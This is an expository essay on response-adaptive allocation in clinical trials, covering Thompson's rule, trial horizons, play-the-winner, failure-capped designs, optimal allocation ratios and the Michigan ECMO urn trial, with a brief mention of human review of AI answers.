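# Adaptive allocation when failures are costly, in clinical trials and in AI oversight

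## Learning which treatment is better while patients bear the failures

Adaptive allocation uses the results so far to decide where the next case goes. Its oldest use is in clinical trials, where doctors comparing two treatments assign more of the later patients to whichever has done better so far. Statisticians have worked on the idea since the 1930s, but trialists have used it only occasionally, and people still argue about whether they should. A similar problem comes up outside medicine when there is more to check than people can check, as when a tax office has more returns than its auditors can examine or a company has more answers from an AI model than its staff can read.

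The simplest medical version has two treatments, A and B, and patients who arrive one at a time. Each option being compared is called an *arm*. Each patient either does well or suffers a *failure*, a bad outcome such as death. One arm has a lower failure rate, but nobody knows which. *Regret* is the number of failures beyond those expected if every patient had received the better arm. If A succeeds 35% of the time and B 25%, then 100 patients on A would suffer 65 failures on average, while 100 patients split evenly between A and B would suffer 70, so the even split has a regret of 5.

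Most trials use *equal randomization*, in which each patient is equally likely to be assigned to any arm throughout the trial. Their designers focus mainly on the probability of a *type I error*, which is declaring a difference where there is none, and on *power*, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. They usually limit the probability of a type I error to 5% or less. *Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that a trial comparing treatments with success rates of 0.25 and 0.35 needs at least 654 patients for 80% power. With 654 patients, about 327 receive the worse treatment, resulting in about 33 more failures than if they had received the better one.

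*Response-adaptive randomization* still assigns treatments at random but changes the probabilities as outcomes come in. Randomness matters because an investigator who can predict the next assignment may, knowingly or not, choose which patient to enroll for it.

### Thompson's rule

Adaptive allocation is older than the modern clinical trial. In *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, Thompson (1933) worked out how to use small samples from two treatments to calculate the probability P that one is better than the other. He suggested dividing the next patients between the treatments according to P.

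Suppose four patients have taken A, with three successes and one failure, and four have taken B, with one success and three failures. Thompson started from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first patient. With this prior, the expected success rate after four patients is 4/6 for A and 2/6 for B. Four patients per arm is very little evidence, so the plausible rates for the two arms overlap considerably. The probability that A is better is 226/252, or about 0.897.

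You can check that figure with a box of balls, much like Thompson did. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, described a machine he had made from the lid of a cardboard box and some ball bearings, part of which he had dulled with copper sulphate. For the case above, the box would hold five bright balls for A and five dull ones for B (one per patient, plus one). Shaking the box lines the balls up in random order. If two bright balls (A's failures plus one) come before four dull ones (B's failures plus one), the next patient gets A; otherwise, the patient gets B. The first five balls always determine the result. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten come first. B is chosen only if those five include no bright ball (1 way) or exactly one (25 ways), so A is chosen in the other 226.

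So the next patient gets A with probability 0.897 and B with probability 0.103. If that patient takes A and does well, P rises to about 0.93. If A fails, P drops to about 0.82. The new P then sets the odds for the following patient. Statisticians now use the name *Thompson sampling* for choosing each arm with the current probability that it is the best one. The box of 1935 was certainly a lottery, but it is a little unclear whether Thompson had one in mind in 1933. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the biostatistician Donald Berry remarked that Thompson "didn't quite say" to assign patients with that probability.

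Thompson chose P as the probability of giving the next patient A because it makes the two possible mistakes equally likely. If Q is 1 − P, the chance of giving A when B is better is PQ, and so is the chance of giving B when A is better. The total chance of giving the worse treatment is therefore 2PQ, here about 0.19, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.10 for always giving the treatment that is currently ahead. Thompson sampling is riskier for this patient than following the leader, but it gives the doctors more evidence about B.

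Thompson tried his machine on invented treatments. With failure rates of 1/2 and 1/4, two runs of 100 patients put only 10 and 13 on the worse arm, compared with about 50 under equal randomization. The machine also recovered quickly when he deliberately gave it unlucky starts. These were a handful of runs with large differences between the arms. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) points out that when the difference is small, the rule can be more likely than equal randomization to send patients to the inferior treatment, even though it favors the better one on average.

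Evidence about a treatment is useful only if there are later patients who can benefit from it. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, works through a case with uniform priors and four patients. Suppose the first two patients receive arm 1, and the first does well but the second does badly. Arm 1 now has an expected success rate of 1/2, the same as the untried arm 2, so either arm is equally good for the third patient. But the doctor would learn more from a result on arm 2 and could use it to help the fourth patient, so arm 2 is the right choice. The best plan for all four patients gives an average success rate of 5/9, compared with 1/2 for any plan that ignores the results. With 100 patients, the best plan averages 0.649. Someone who knew both success rates from the start could average 2/3, the highest rate possible.

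### How many patients to expose

The *horizon*, N, is everyone the decision will affect, both in the study and after it. Berry credits two statisticians, Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton, with introducing it independently. Colton (1963), in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, considered a very plain design. Give each arm to n patients, see which arm does better, and give that one to the remaining N − 2n. He counted a single cost, the harm to patients who get the worse treatment, because he thought the costs of running the experiment did not belong on the same scale. When each outcome is simply a success or a failure, the expected number of excess failures is

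d[n + (N − 2n)U]

where d is the difference in success rates and U is the chance of choosing wrongly. Chitgopekar (1983), in *A Note on Selecting the Better Binomial Population*, uses this expression, with a random choice in case of a tie, as the benchmark for a design that stops after a set number of failures instead.

In the bracket, n is the number of participants certain to get the worse arm during the study, and (N − 2n)U is the expected number who get it afterwards because the study picked the wrong winner. A larger study increases the first number and reduces the second.

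With success rates of 0.25 and 0.35 again, d is 0.1. The variance of a single outcome is 0.25 × 0.75 on one arm and 0.35 × 0.65 on the other, which add up to 0.415. By the normal approximation, U is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −0.1√(n/0.415). The table gives the n that minimizes excess failures at four horizons. Two of them are real-world figures from *Randomization Restrictions* (2025), which puts the American horizon at no more than 200,000 people for a rare disease and about 6,600 for an ultra-rare one.

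| Horizon N | Best n per arm | Share of the horizon in the study | Excess failures in the study | Excess failures after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92 | 18% | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| 6,600 | 215 | 6.5% | 21.5 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 245 | 4.9% | 24.5 | 7.2 |
| 200,000 | 469 | 0.5% | 46.9 | 7.7 |

When the number of people affected rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the total number of excess failures roughly doubles, from 14.8 to 31.7, so the number per person affected falls by almost four fifths. Nearly all of the additional failures occur among study participants, while the number after the study hardly changes.

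A larger horizon justifies this because each extra pair of patients in the study lowers U for more people outside it. Suppose a study already has 92 patients per arm and adds one more pair. One of the two now certainly gets the worse arm, whereas each would have had about a 7% chance of getting it had both waited. The pair therefore receives about 0.86 more wrong treatments on average. Adding the pair also lowers U by about 0.001 for everybody outside the study. With 816 people waiting, that prevents about 0.87 wrong treatments, which nearly equals the increase within the pair, so 92 per arm is the right place to stop. With 9,816 people waiting, it prevents more than 10, and stopping at 92 would lead to 76 excess failures in total instead of 32. Small departures from the optimum matter little. At N = 1,000, a study with 85 or 100 per arm does worse by less than a tenth of one failure.

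If all later patients get the treatment that appears better, the conventional trial with 327 patients per arm produces about 33 excess failures at a horizon of 1,000, more than twice the minimum. At a horizon of 10,000 it produces 35, which is close to the minimum. This trial size is best for a horizon of roughly 30,000, so anyone who chooses 80% power for this comparison is implicitly assuming about that many patients.

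Colton complained that error levels are arbitrary and that doctors often find it hard to name the difference they want to detect. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) interprets the power calculation more sympathetically. In the simplest case, where both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand and both mistakes are equally bad, requiring a one-sided 5% error rate with 90% power amounts to requiring a 92.8% chance of the right decision. That goal is sensible, but it still doesn't take N into account. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) objects on similar grounds to fixed p-value thresholds in policy research, because they ignore the cost and value of further data. It recommends reporting the cost of waiting at which collecting more evidence just breaks even.

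Of course, nobody knows d before the trial. Colton dealt with this by averaging over a bell curve of possible differences centered on zero, for outcomes that follow a normal distribution. The best share of the horizon to put on each arm is then

1 / (3 + √(9 + 4R)), with R = Nσ₀²/(2σ²)

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the plausible differences and σ that of individual outcomes. Put in a σ₀ of 10 percentage points and a σ² of 0.21 (about right for success rates near 0.3), and the best n is about 76 when N is 1,000 and about 294 when N is 10,000. These are not far from 92 and 245. The share per arm never exceeds one sixth, whatever the values, so on this model a fixed-size trial should never enroll more than a third of the people it is meant to help. Colton also let the trial stop as soon as one arm had pulled far enough ahead, which raised the expected net gain by between 11.5% and 25.3%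 in the cases he tabulated.

The horizon is uncertain too. Colton suggested estimating it by multiplying the number of new cases a year by the time until another treatment is ready for testing. The estimate will be rough, but the order of magnitude is what matters. Berry contrasts two extremes, coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 Americans a year, and Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder that affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States. For coronary disease, he accepts that a large randomized trial might be roughly right. For Tay–Sachs, he would give a new therapy to every available patient until the death rate showed that it was no improvement. According to Robertson and colleagues, trial designers almost never take prevalence into account.

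### Individual and collective ethics

The formula gives a failure in the study the same weight as a failure after it. Berry defends that weighting, but doctors don't usually think this way about the patient in front of them. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, uses Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz's distinction between *collective ethics*, which aims at the greatest total benefit for the group, and *individual ethics*, which aims at the greatest benefit for each patient at the moment of treatment.

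In the example above, equal randomization gives each participant an even chance of receiving the worse treatment, which adds 5 percentage points to their risk of failure. For a patient who arrives after the study, the added risk is about 0.7 points when N is 1,000 and less than 0.1 when N is 10,000. A larger horizon therefore benefits the group as a whole but doesn't reduce the risk to participants.

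Advocates of response-adaptive randomization often present it as a concession to individual ethics, but Sim seems right to deny this. In the worked case, Thompson's rule still gives the next patient a 10% chance of receiving the treatment that the evidence disfavors. The usual defense, that most patients get the better arm, is about patients as a group rather than each individual. Sim quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who held that a doctor with enough evidence to lower the odds of assigning B should give the next patient A "not just with high probability, but with certainty".

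*Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure* (Kundu, Dey and Biswas, 2026) compares random assignment with a rule that always picks the arm with the better average so far. When the arms differ, that rule keeps the smaller group bounded in size however long the trial runs. But its assignments are predictable, and an unlucky start can make it abandon the better arm. If a rule keeps sending a fixed fraction of patients to the worse arm, the harm grows in proportion to the trial's size. At 10%, 100 patients out of 1,000 get the worse treatment, or 1,000 out of 10,000. Thompson sampling falls between these two rules, since the worse arm's share shrinks as evidence accumulates.

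A different defense rests on *clinical equipoise*, which means that the expert community as a whole is still uncertain which treatment is better. The philosopher Alex London argues that if some competent doctors would still prescribe B, a patient who gets B by random assignment is not wronged, whatever the odds. Sim finds this persuasive as a defense of unequal odds, but thinks it is less clear why the odds should then change with each result.

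Even for patients as a group, adaptive allocation is not automatically better, because an adaptive trial may need more patients to reach the same power, a drawback that *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (2025) also notes. For example, an adaptive trial that assigns 40% of its 200 patients to the worse arm puts 80 people there, while a trial that splits 150 patients equally puts 75 there. Whether the larger trial is still worthwhile depends on what the extra patients would have received outside it and on how many other people are waiting for the answer.

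Applying this reasoning to the oversight of AI systems requires deciding what counts as an arm, who bears a failure, and what burden an observation imposes. In a drug trial, the patient who supplies the observation may also suffer the failure. When a reviewer reads an AI model's answer before it reaches the user, the observation takes staff time but may spare the user harm.

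## Choosing the better treatment with a cap on failures

A fixed-size study sets the number of patients in advance but leaves the number of failures to chance. Between 1969 and 1983, several statisticians developed designs that instead stop when the outcomes reach a chosen count. Some have a *failure budget*, which is the number of failures allowed before the investigators must stop the study or make a decision.

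The earliest of them also used no horizon. In *Play-the-Winner Sampling for Selecting the Better of Two Binomial Populations*, Sobel and Weiss (1969) called any forecast of the number of future patients "very hypothetical". They instead required a set probability of choosing the better arm, such as 95%, whenever the two success rates differ by at least a set amount. Among designs that meet this requirement, they preferred the one with the fewest avoidable failures, that is, the least regret within the study.

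### Play-the-winner

The rule they examined is *play-the-winner*. A coin toss picks the arm for the first patient. The next patient gets the same arm after a success and the other arm after a failure. Robertson and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Robbins in 1952 and Marvin Zelen in 1969.

After a failure on A, the next patient receives B, and patients keep receiving B until it fails. Failures therefore alternate between the arms, and the two failure counts never differ by more than one. Many more patients can end up on the better arm, because its failures are further apart. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B 70%, a run on A lasts 10 patients on average and a run on B lasts 3.3. About 75% of patients then receive A, and the overall failure rate is 15%, compared with 20% for an even split and 10% if everyone received A.

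The advantage is much smaller when both treatments usually fail. With success rates of 0.35 and 0.25, runs average 1.5 and 1.3 patients, so only 54% of patients receive the better arm. The rule also needs each result before the next patient arrives, and anyone who knows the last result can predict the next assignment. A later version keeps the assignment random by drawing it from an urn. Play-the-winner also never settles on one arm. In the first example, a quarter of the patients would receive the worse treatment for as long as the study ran, so it needs a stopping rule.

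In *Play-the-Winner Rule and Inverse Sampling*, Sobel and Weiss (1969) stopped the trial once either arm had r successes and declared that arm the winner. Statisticians call this *inverse sampling* because the designer fixes the number of successes and lets the number of patients vary. The natural comparison is paired sampling, in which patients enter in pairs, one on each arm, until an arm reaches r successes.

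The two methods are equally accurate. To see why, suppose each arm's sequence of outcomes were fixed in advance. Under paired sampling, the arm with fewer failures before its rth success reaches that success first, and a coin toss settles a tie. Under play-the-winner, each failure ends an arm's turn, so an arm with two failures before its rth success needs three turns to reach it. The arm with fewer failures therefore finishes first again. If the arms tie, the one that started wins, and a coin toss chose which arm started.

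Play-the-winner picks the same arm with fewer patients, though. Suppose r is 3, A's list reads success, failure, success, success, and B's reads success, failure, failure, success. Paired sampling goes through all four pairs, using eight patients with three failures. Play-the-winner uses six patients with two failures if it starts with A, and seven patients with three failures if it starts with B. A wins in every case. Berry and Young (1977), in *A Note on Inverse Sampling Procedures for Selecting the Best Binomial Population*, proved that for any number of arms and any success rates, both methods pick the best arm with the same probability, but play-the-winner tends to use fewer patients and produce fewer failures on every arm.

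When the success rates are 0.9 and 0.7 and r = 21, paired sampling takes about 47 patients on average, with 9 failures, while play-the-winner takes about 32, with 5 failures. Both methods have a little over a 95% chance of choosing the better arm.

The choice of 21 needs some explanation, because the table that Sobel and Weiss printed gives r = 13 for a difference of 0.2 and a 95% chance of a correct choice. That number appears to be a slip. They show that the hardest case has success rates centered near 2/3, where the chance of a correct choice is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Δ√(27r/8), with Δ the difference in success rates. Solving for r gives

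r = 8λ² / (27Δ²)

where λ is 1.645 for a 95% chance. With Δ = 0.2 this is just over 20, so r should be 21. Nearly every entry in the table matches the same formula with λ in place of λ². For a difference of 0.1, the table has 49 where the formula gives 81. With success rates of about 0.77 and 0.57, stopping at 13 successes gives only about a 90% chance of a correct choice. The slip doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods, which holds for every r.

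The stopping rule does affect whether play-the-winner causes fewer avoidable failures. In their companion report, Sobel and Weiss stopped when one arm was a set number of successes ahead of the other. With this rule, when the difference to detect is small and the required accuracy is high, play-the-winner causes fewer avoidable failures than paired sampling only if the success rates average more than 3/4. Under play-the-winner, one long run of successes can put an arm far ahead by luck, so guaranteeing a given accuracy takes a lead about four times as large as under paired sampling. Paired sampling causes roughly as many avoidable failures as its required lead, while play-the-winner causes roughly its required lead times the failure rate, which is the smaller number only when the failure rate is below 1/4.

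### Stopping on failures

Stopping at r successes tends to keep failures low but doesn't cap them. In an appendix, Sobel and Weiss considered waiting for r failures on each arm and then choosing the arm that had treated more patients. Play-the-winner suits this plan because it keeps the two arms' failure counts close together. The study always ends with 2r failures, but nobody knows beforehand how many patients it will take. An arm with failure rate q needs r/q patients on average to reach r failures.

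The same formula for r applies here, but the hardest case now has success rates near 1/3, so r is much larger than necessary for treatments that usually work. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.7, waiting for 21 failures per arm would take 280 patients and 42 failures, while 5 failures per arm would give about a 95% chance of choosing correctly. Sobel and Weiss found that, for small differences, counting failures takes fewer patients than counting successes when success rates are below one half, and more when they are above it.

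In Chitgopekar's design, patients enter in pairs, the two treatments are randomly assigned within each pair, and the study stops as soon as either treatment has k failures. All later patients get the other treatment. If both treatments reach k failures in the same pair, a coin toss decides which one later patients get. The study can never have more than 2k failures, however bad the treatments are.

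He worked out the case k = 1 in full. Take success rates of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B again. Each pair has four possible results:

- Both patients do well, with probability 0.63, and the study continues.
- Only the patient on B fails, with probability 0.27, and A wins.
- Only the patient on A fails, with probability 0.07, and B wins.
- Both fail, with probability 0.03, and a coin toss picks the winner.

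The study stops at any given pair with probability 0.37, and it stops there and chooses A with probability 0.27 + 0.015 = 0.285. The chance of choosing A is therefore 0.285/0.37, or 77%. On average the study enrolls 5.4 patients and has 1.08 failures, and it never has more than 2 failures.

A conventional study of about the same size would give each arm to three patients. It would choose correctly 71% of the time and average 1.2 failures, with a maximum of six. Chitgopekar proved that, for a given difference in success rates, his rule's maximum regret is no greater than that of a fixed study of the same average size. In his calculations for a horizon of 30 patients, his rule did better at every pair of unequal success rates he tried.

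But a larger fixed study may do better than either. Suppose the horizon is 1,000. Chitgopekar's rule exposes only 2.7 people on average to the worse arm during the study, but there is a 23% chance that everyone treated after the study gets it too. Its regret is 0.2 × (2.7 + 994.6 × 0.23), or about 46 failures. Colton's fixed design with 37 patients per arm would have a regret of about 10. A limit of one or two failures protects the people in the study very well, but leads to many more failures among the people who come after them. It makes sense when few people will be treated after the study, or when a second failure would be intolerable for some other reason.

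### What a failure buys

A larger k makes the choice more reliable. Suppose failures are rare, equal numbers of patients take each arm, and failures are three times as common on B. Each new failure then falls on B with probability 3/4. The study stops when one arm reaches k failures and chooses the other arm, so it chooses correctly if B reaches k first. The total number of failures is almost never more than 2k − 1, because two failures in the same pair are very unlikely.

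| Stop when one arm has | Most failures possible | Correct choice if B fails twice as often | Correct choice if B fails three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 3 failures | 5 | 79% | 90% |
| 5 failures | 9 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 failures | 19 | 94% | 99% |

These figures depend only on the ratio of the two failure rates. Failure rates of 0.1% and 0.3% give the same chance of a correct choice as rates of 1% and 3%, but they require about ten times as many patients, because failures arrive about once every 500 patients instead of once every 50. So when failures are rare, the failure budget determines how much researchers can learn from a study, and the failure rate affects only how many patients they must enroll.

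The same is true of estimating a single failure rate. The number of patients needed to see r failures has mean r/q and variance rp/q², where p is the success rate and q = 1 − p is the failure rate. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a relative error of √(p/r). When failures are rare, p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√r, and halving it takes four times as many failures. The estimate is typically off by about 20% after 25 failures, 10% after 100 and 5% after 400. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, seeing 100 failures takes about 100,000 patients.

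Modern trials routinely use this fact. In an *event-driven trial*, investigators continue until a set number of events, such as deaths, have occurred. As *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* explains, the required number depends on the size of the treatment effect, the allocation ratio, the power and the type I error. It does not depend on how quickly patients enroll or how long each stays in the study. Investigators who misjudge the death rate will still reach the planned power, but they may have to wait longer.

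The usual formula, for a trial with equal randomization, 80% power and a two-sided type I error of 5%, is

number of events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log HR)²

HR is the *hazard ratio*, the death rate at any given moment on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. The formula requires 247 deaths for a hazard ratio of 0.7 and 379 for a hazard ratio of 0.75. EFFORT II, a trial of continued nutritional therapy after patients leave the hospital, also has a target of 247 deaths. *Design and rationale of the EFFORTII project* describes a plan to enroll at least 802 people to reach that target, and up to 1,200 if the effect turns out to be smaller.

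Most of the 247 patients who die in the trial would die whichever treatment they received. If the therapy works as well as hoped, giving it to everyone would prevent about 40 of these deaths. The total number of deaths determines how much the investigators learn, but the regret counts only the deaths that the better treatment would have prevented.

Because the information comes from events, their split between the arms also affects power. The variance of the estimated log hazard ratio is about 1/D₁ + 1/D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of events on each arm. For a fixed total, this is smallest when the two are equal. Yung, Rufibach and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing events, not patients, maximizes power of the logrank test*, confirmed this in simulations of trials with a constant hazard ratio. If the new treatment halves the death rate and follow-up is short, the most powerful trial puts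 two patients on it for every one on the old treatment. Play-the-winner balances events in this way automatically, but the gain in power is usually modest. In EFFORT II, about 145 deaths on one arm and 102 on the other would give nearly as much power as 120 on each. Yung and colleagues also warn that randomizing 2:1 can delay the result considerably, because deaths come more slowly when more patients get the better treatment.

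### The square-root rule

The designs so far count failures. Another approach is to assign a penalty to each observation and find the allocation that gives the most precise comparison for a fixed total penalty. *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) credits the general version of this problem to Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of patients on the two arms, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances of a single outcome, and c₁ and c₂ the prices of one observation. The estimated difference between the arms has variance

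σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

and the total price is c₁n₁ + c₂n₂. One more patient on arm 1 lowers the variance by about σ₁²/n₁². Each unit of price spent there therefore lowers it by σ₁²/(c₁n₁²). If a unit bought a bigger reduction on one arm than on the other, moving some of the spending to that arm would help. At the best allocation the two reductions must be equal, which gives

n₁/n₂ = √(σ₁²/c₁) / √(σ₂²/c₂)

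The *square-root rule* gives each arm observations in proportion to the square root of the ratio of its variance to the price of one observation. A noisier arm gets more patients because there is more noise to average out, and an arm with a higher price gets fewer. If the price of an observation is four times as high on arm 1 as on arm 2 and the variances are equal, arm 1 should get half as many observations as arm 2.

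If every patient has a price of one, the rule makes each arm's share proportional to its standard deviation. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper on survey sampling. For outcomes that are either successes or failures, the variance is pq, so each arm's share is proportional to √(pq).

Neyman allocation gives the most precision for a given number of patients, but it doesn't distinguish between successes and failures. The variance pq is largest when the success rate is one half. If both treatments usually work, the worse one has a success rate closer to one half and gets more patients. With success rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.218, so 58% of patients get the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues note that this happens whenever the two success rates add up to more than 1.

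When the two arms' success rates add up to less than 1, the better arm gets more patients. *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?* (Pin, Baas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 60-patient cancer trial in which a new drug has a 30% response rate and a placebo 5%. Giving the drug to two thirds of the patients instead of half raises the expected number of responses from 10.5 to 13 and the power from 80.0% to 81.5%.

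In 2001, William Rosenberger and four colleagues looked for the allocation with the fewest expected failures at a given precision. Their solution follows from the square-root rule when each patient is weighted by q, the probability that the treatment fails. An arm with success rate p has variance pq, and dividing by q leaves p, so each arm's share is proportional to √p. The better arm always gets more patients, but sometimes only slightly more. With success rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the square roots are 0.949 and 0.975, and 50.7% of patients get the better treatment.

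When both treatments work well, neither the 2001 allocation nor Neyman allocation improves much on an equal split. An equal split of 1,000 patients has 75 expected failures. The 2001 allocation reaches the same precision with 1,004 patients and about 0.01 fewer expected failures. Neyman allocation needs only 976 patients but has about 77 expected failures. *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* (2026) gives a general formula for how many more patients equal allocation needs than Neyman allocation. The increase is 4% when one standard deviation is 1.5 times the other, 11% when it is twice the other and 25% when it is three times the other.

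### Differences and ratios

Both allocations assume that the investigators want to estimate the difference between the success rates, here 5 percentage points. If they instead want to estimate the ratio of the failure rates, here one half, they need very different allocations.

The precision of a ratio depends on the relative error of each failure rate. A failure rate q estimated from n patients has a relative variance of about p/(nq), so p/q replaces pq in the square-root rule. If every patient has a weight of one, each arm's share is proportional to √(p/q), which puts 59% of patients on the better arm. If each patient is weighted by the arm's failure rate q, the share is proportional to √p/q, which puts 67% on the better arm.

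The table compares all of these allocations at success rates of 0.90 and 0.95. Each uses enough patients to estimate its target (the difference or the ratio) as precisely as an equal split of 1,000 patients would.

| Target | Price of a patient | Share on the better arm | Patients | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, with an equal split | – | 50% | 1,000 | 75 |
| Difference | One (Neyman) | 42% | 976 | 77 |
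| Difference | Failure rate (Rosenberger, 2001) | 51% | 1,004 | 75 |
| Ratio of failure rates | One | 59% | 967 | 68 |
| Ratio of failure rates | Failure rate | 67% | 995 | 66 |

The last allocation saves 9 failures and 5 patients compared with the equal split. It has about 33 failures on each arm, because two estimated failure rates have about the same relative precision when they are based on similar numbers of failures. Patients on the better arm fail half as often, so that arm must have twice as many patients to reach the same number of failures. Play-the-winner would also put two thirds of the patients on the better arm. For rare failures, this simple rule from the 1950s is therefore close to the best allocation for estimating how many times more often one treatment fails than the other.

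The choice of target depends on what the estimate is for. A health service that wants to know how many deaths a new drug would prevent needs the difference. A ratio is more useful if the baseline risk varies between hospitals but the drug cuts it by about the same proportion everywhere. In *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the odds ratio, another common measure of effect. They argue that sweeping claims for or against adaptive allocation often depend on an unstated choice of measure.

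If the investigators only want to know which treatment is better, the choice of scale shouldn't matter, since the difference and the ratio always rank the treatments the same way. Yet one formula puts 58% of patients on the worse arm and the other puts 59% on the better one, though both are supposed to get the most from each patient. They conflict because they rely on the normal approximation, which is less reliable for the large errors that would reverse the ranking. For this reason, *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) questions the claim that Neyman allocation maximizes power. It uses large-deviations theory, which directly addresses the probability of such errors, and concludes that an equal split is optimal or nearly so. At success rates of 0.90 and 0.95, a calculation of this kind puts about 53% of patients on the worse arm.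 An equal split is also practical because investigators can use it without knowing the success rates.

The other allocations do require the success rates, which investigators have to estimate during the trial. This can greatly increase false positives. Pin, Villar and Rosenberger (2025), in *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses*, simulated trials of 50 patients in which both treatments had a success rate of 20%. Each trial started with two patients per arm and then followed the estimated allocation. With a standard test, Neyman allocation declared a difference in 82% of these trials and the 2001 allocation in 80%, compared with 6% under equal randomization. If both of the first patients on an arm fail, its estimated variance is zero. The formula then assigns almost no more patients to that arm, and the test treats the arm's success rate as known exactly. Splitting patients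 evenly whenever an estimated variance was zero reduced both error rates to about 8%, but it also gave up much of the benefit of adapting.

Their own solution was to change the test as well as the allocation. They tried it on figures from CALISTO, a trial of a drug for blood clots in the leg, in which 94.1% of patients on placebo and 99.1% of those on the drug did well. With 1,502 patients, their version of the failure-minimizing rule assigned 83% to the drug and produced about 25 more successes than an equal split. It kept the type I error rate at 4.7% and had almost 100% power.

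## The newborn ECMO trials, 1985 to 1996

*Comment* (Lin and Wei, 1989) describes two trials as the first well-documented ones with adaptive assignment. Both tested a machine that keeps newborn babies alive while their lungs recover. Doctors at the University of Michigan assigned treatments using a randomized form of play-the-winner, and doctors at two Harvard hospitals used a cap on deaths.

*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (ECMO) adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A tube draws blood from near the baby's heart, and a pump sends it through an artificial lung and back into the body. Conventional care relies on a ventilator, which can injure the lungs at the pressures very sick babies need. ECMO lets the lungs rest, but it requires surgery and a blood thinner, and doctors feared it would cause bleeding in the brain.

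Early results were very promising. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, reported that ECMO had saved 28 of 40 dying babies with birth weights above 2 kg. Several centers had survival rates of 80% or more with ECMO among babies whose doctors put their chances at 20% or less without it. But Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, pointed out that these studies had no comparison group and that nobody had published the data behind the 20% estimate. A randomized trial of ECMO in adults had already failed to show any benefit.

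### The Michigan urn

Bartlett's team felt obliged to run a randomized trial but did not want to withhold ECMO from half the babies. They chose the *randomized play-the-winner* urn, the less predictable version of play-the-winner that L. J. Wei and S. Durham had published in 1978.

The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. For each baby, the statisticians drew a ball at random, assigned that treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survived, they added a ball for the same treatment. If the baby died, they added one for the other treatment. They would stop once they had added ten balls of one kind, and later babies would all get the treatment that had done better. The draws went as follows:

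- The first baby had an even chance of either treatment, got ECMO and survived. The urn now held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball.
- The second baby had a 1/3 chance of conventional care, got it and died, which made it three balls to one.
- The third baby had a 3/4 chance of ECMO, got it and survived, which made it four to one.
- The next seven babies all got ECMO and survived, while the chance of drawing ECMO rose from 4/5 to 10/11.

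The team had now added ten ECMO balls, so it stopped drawing. Two more babies then received ECMO and survived. In the published result, all 11 babies on ECMO survived and the one baby on conventional care died. Three of the 11 died later, including one who had bled in the brain while on ECMO.

Such a lopsided split was not a freak result. Suppose ECMO always works and conventional care always fails. Every outcome then adds an ECMO ball, so the chance that the first ten babies all get ECMO is

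1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11

or about 9%. The chance that exactly one of the ten gets conventional care is (1/11)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 27%. Together that makes 36%. The table gives the same probability for other survival rates. The rates of 97% and 60% are close to what the Harvard doctors later observed.

| Survival on ECMO | Survival on conventional care | Chance that at most one of the first ten babies gets conventional care |
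|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 36% |
| 90% | 10% | 24% |
| 97% | 60% | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |

Even if the two treatments were equally good, with 80% survival on each, there would be a 21% chance that one of them got at most one of the first ten babies. Because the urn starts with only two balls, the first few results greatly affect the odds for later assignments.

Bartlett and colleagues conceded that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Under the most extreme survival rates in the table, starting with three pairs would have cut the chance of such a split from 36% to 13%. It would also have raised the expected number of babies on conventional care from 2.0 to 3.1, which at those rates means about one more death.

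### What one control patient can show

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that their study "proves that ECMO improves survival". The study certainly gave good evidence that most babies survive on ECMO. Eight more babies received it after the trial and all survived, bringing the total to 19 survivors out of 19. The team could therefore be 99% confident that the true survival rate on ECMO was above 78.5%.

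Comparing the two treatments requires a survival rate for each, and one control patient is too few to estimate the rate for conventional care. Even if 80% of these babies would have survived on conventional care, a single control patient would still have had a 20% chance of dying. The one control patient was also the sickest baby in the trial. The team relied instead on past experience at their hospital, where, before 1981, more than 90% of babies who met the entry criteria had died. But care may have improved since then, and Ware noted that another center had reported 15 survivors out of 15 with a modified form of ventilation.

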